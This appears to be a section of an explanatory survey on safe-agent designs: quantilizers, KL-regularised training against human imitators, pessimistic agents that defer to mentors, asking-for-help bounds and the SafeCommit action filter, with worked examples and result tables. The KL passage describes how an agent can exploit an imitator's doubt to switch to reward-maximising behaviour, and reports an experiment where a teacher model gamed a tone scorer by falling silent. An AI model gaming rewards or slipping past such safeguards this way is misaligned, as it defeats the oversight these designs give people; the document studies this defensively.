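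Suppose a stock trader has 1,000 equally likely plans, and the most profitable one would also crash the market. The trader picks that plan one time in 1,000, an agent that maximises profit always picks it, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks it one time in ten. The quantilizer's rate is a hundred times the trader's, which is the most the bound allows. A quantilizer reaches this limit when the harmful action also looks like one of the best.

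No other method gets more utility than a quantilizer under the same bound. If an agent took some action *a* with probability above *p*(*a*)/*q*, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound. A quantilizer gets the most utility within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as it permits.

The bound depends on how safe the ordinary behaviour is. If the trader's own chance of disaster is 1%, a bound of 100 times that is 100%, which gives no protection. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The hidden harms and benefits of a person's actions may roughly cancel out, but a quantilizer can multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits.

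### Repeated choices

A quantilizer's risk adds up when it acts many times, and it can grow much faster if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster takes three particular choices in a row, and the person makes all three with probability 10⁻⁶. A quantilizer that ranks each choice separately with *q* = 0.01 can make each one 100 times as likely. That can make the combination a million times as likely, so the disaster becomes certain. Ranking whole plans instead of single actions limits the increase to a factor of 100, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans and a way to search it.

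The forum reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A generative model trained on human behaviour could supply the base distribution, and the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from such a model, suitably conditioned, as a natural way to build a quantilizer. The base distribution would then be an imitation of human behaviour, which weakens the guarantee.

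### When the trusted behaviour is an imitation

Developers of language models already use a related restraint. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further with rewards and penalise it for moving away from the original model. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give to each action. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, averaged over the trained model's own behaviour. If the divergence is finite, any action that is impossible under the original model is also impossible under the trained one.

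*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint may fail when the original model only imitates the people the developers trust. Training on what people do can't teach an imitator to exclude everything they would never do. Suppose a careful employee never deletes shared folders. An imitator with limited data can't be sure of this and gives deletion a probability of 1%. An agent that deletes shared folders 1% of the time then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the employee.

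A capable agent can exploit this doubt. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable theory of the person and gives more weight to shorter ones. Every theory has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will maximise the agent's reward. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the variant starts with 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original theory's weight. Data from before the event cannot reduce this share, because both theories make the same predictions about it. Once the event happens, the agent can act as the variant predicts, which adds about 20 bits of divergence in total, however long the agent continues.

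The real number of bits would be larger, but more training data hardly increases it. As the dataset grows, it includes more of the simple events, so the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

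They also ran an experiment in which a language model, Mixtral, played both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get replies with a positive tone, and limited its total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program counted silence as neutral. The first few silences used up much of the allowed divergence, but staying silent after that added almost none.

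A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this, so the agent was probably further from real people than from the model. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat one in 89% of comparisons. The experiment involves weak models and a harmless outcome, so it doesn't test the whole theorem, but it shows an agent using a small divergence budget once to switch to simple behaviour unlike a person's.

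Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any credible theory of the person assigns to it. (The credible theories are chosen by the same rule as in the Bayesian harm bounds.) Suppose one theory predicts that an employee replies to a message with probability 0.9 and deletes it with probability 0.1, and another predicts 0.8 for replying and 0.2 for forwarding. The imitator then replies with probability 0.8 and never deletes or forwards the message. The remaining 0.2 is the probability that it asks for help.

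If the true theory is among the credible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator therefore stays within that divergence of the person too. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse approximations where a catastrophe is possible. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

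### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) also asks for help, but it pursues rewards instead of imitating anyone. It keeps its most probable world models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case reward across these models. The agent lets a mentor choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

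Over time, the agent performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two options by tossing a coin, and one gives twice the reward of the other, the agent learns to choose the better option more often.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, for example the deletion of the customer database. One possible world model agrees with the true world until the database disappears and then predicts zero reward for ever. Until that happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the true one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep it, every plan that deletes the database has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. The probability that the agent never causes the event without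 its mentor is at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*

where *w* is the prior probability of the world model that predicts zero reward. This is the same kind of twin theory that undermines the Bayesian imitator. An agent that can exploit an unrefuted theory is dangerous, while an agent that has to guard against it is cautious.

The designer doesn't need to describe the event, but *w* is small for events that are complicated to describe. With *w* = 10⁻⁶, 95% confidence requires β of at least 0.99999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest that letting the mentor act for a long time first could raise the weight of the true world. The theorem also assumes that the true world is on the agent's list. For any rich set of models, the agent requires far too much computation to run.

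The guarantee covers harmless new events as well as disasters, so the mentor may need to demonstrate many useful things before the agent will do them. It also stops applying to an event once that event has happened. If the mentor deletes the database by mistake and staff restore it, the theorem does not rule out the agent deleting it later.

### How often an agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no list of world models. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only by asking.

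They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent uses the mentor's answer from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step changes by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to fail in the worst case. Suppose the situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a small risk, and an answer about one section reveals nothing about the rest. With L = 1, the risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and 0.00005 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 0.000025, so its chance of survival is about

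e^(−450,000 × 0.000025) = e^(−11.25) ≈ 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, there are cases in which the mentor would certainly have survived but the agent's chance of survival approaches zero. To avoid such failures in general, an agent has to keep asking at a rate that doesn't fall to zero.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In the example, the right action could vary freely from section to section. But if the agent knows that the mentor brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some fixed limit, a few answers narrow down that limit, which determines whether the mentor brakes at any distance. The class's capacity to fit arbitrary patterns of answers must be limited. Under some measures of this capacity, the situations must also not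 be too concentrated in places that an opponent chooses.

Under these conditions, both the rate of asking and the added risk compared with the mentor fall to zero. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows the heavily weighted ones, which keeps mistakes rare. It updates the weights by asking the mentor at occasional random times. It also asks whenever the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation, which limits the harm from each mistake.

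*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some changes are permanent. Its example is a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell. The agent can't learn by trial and error, because a wrong choice can't be undone, but a mentor can point to the right action.

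The share of steps with a question falls very slowly if a situation takes many variables to describe. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on this share is T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where T is the number of steps and *n* is the number of variables.

| Variables | Over a million steps | Over a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask less often in practice. Still, Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also requires a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which amounts to perfect recognition of unfamiliar situations. The latent filters show how hard this is, since two situations with the same camera image may differ in a way that matters.

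The theory also assumes that the mentor is nearly always safe and answers before the agent has to act. Many agents can face an unfamiliar situation at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut, and that is also when their mentors are busiest.

### Acting only when every remaining possibility is safe

The last approach, *SafeCommit*, looks for missing facts before it asks a person. It releases an action only if the action is safe in every world that is still plausible. For example, an agent has to delete temporary files and send a completion note, relying on its memory of the folder and the recipient. Its memory may be right, but the folder may now hold shared results, which would make deleting it unsafe, or someone may have planted a false address, which would make sending the note unsafe. While all three worlds remain plausible, *SafeCommit* releases neither action.

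The system then runs a harmless check, or probe, choosing the one that should remove the most obstacles to acting for the least effort. Looking up the folder's owner helps here, but asking the user "Are you sure?" may not, because the user may not know that the folder has changed.

The system scores how badly each possible world fits the evidence, such as the age and origin of a memory, and treats a world as plausible if its score is no higher than a cut-off. It sets the cut-off by conformal calibration on past cases whose true world is known, so that the plausible set contains the true world with probability at least 1 − α. The system can allow an unsafe action only if this set excludes the true world, so the probability of allowing one is at most α.

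The test used simulated episodes with three to six possible worlds each, and α was 5%.

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting world | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Make one random probe, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5% | 44.7% |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% |

A single random probe is enough to remove most unsafe actions. SafeCommit's choice of probes and its stricter rule for acting cut the remainder by nearly half. The rule is just as safe without probes, but the agent then gives up on more than half of its tasks.

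The simulator always included the true world among the candidates. A real system has to propose the candidates itself, perhaps with a language model, and may miss the true one. If it does so with probability β, the bound becomes α + β. In a separate test that left out the true world in about 10% of episodes, the share of unsafe actions rose to 10.1%. The system still never declined to act, because a wrong action could be acceptable in all the remaining worlds. More calibration can't fix this, because it only adjusts the cut-off for worlds already among the candidates.

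The 5% limit also applies to each decision separately, so the risk adds up over a long task. *SafeCommit* suggests dividing a total risk budget among the decisions and leaves better guarantees for long tasks as an open problem.

### What each approach takes for granted

| Approach | What the designer must already have | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | A safe starting point and a correct limit on how fast safety changes | A test that looks safe can fail |
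| Quantilizer | A base policy that causes harm far less often than *q* | The bound permits frequent harm |
| Asking a mentor | A competent mentor, and either a simple class of policies with a measure of similarity or a list of world models that includes the true one | The agent copies the mentor's errors or fails to ask |
| SafeCommit | A complete list of the relevant possibilities, and correct judgements of what is safe in each | The system approves an unsafe action without hesitating |

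A safe starting point is usually the easiest of these to find, because most organisations already have some way of working that does no harm. The smoothness assumption, however, fits software agents poorly. One extra character in a shell command can change which folder it deletes, so a command that closely resembles a safe one may be disastrous. An agent that asks only in unfamiliar situations has the same weakness if it judges familiarity by how similar the text is.

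A quantilizer doesn't need a measure of similarity, but its designer needs evidence that the base policy is safe. To show with 95% confidence that people cause a particular disaster less than once in a million actions, the designer needs records of about three million independent actions, none of which caused it. Such records may exist for driving or card payments, but not for most of the new tasks people want agents to do.

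A complete list of possibilities seems the hardest requirement to meet in an open world, though it may be feasible for a narrow action such as deleting a file, where ownership, links and backups cover most of what can go wrong. Designers can also combine the approaches, since *SafeCommit* can pass a decision to a human mentor when its probes run out, and the mentor can catch some of the cases the list leaves unresolved. But the agent does this only when it notices a doubt, and waiting for the answer has to be safe.
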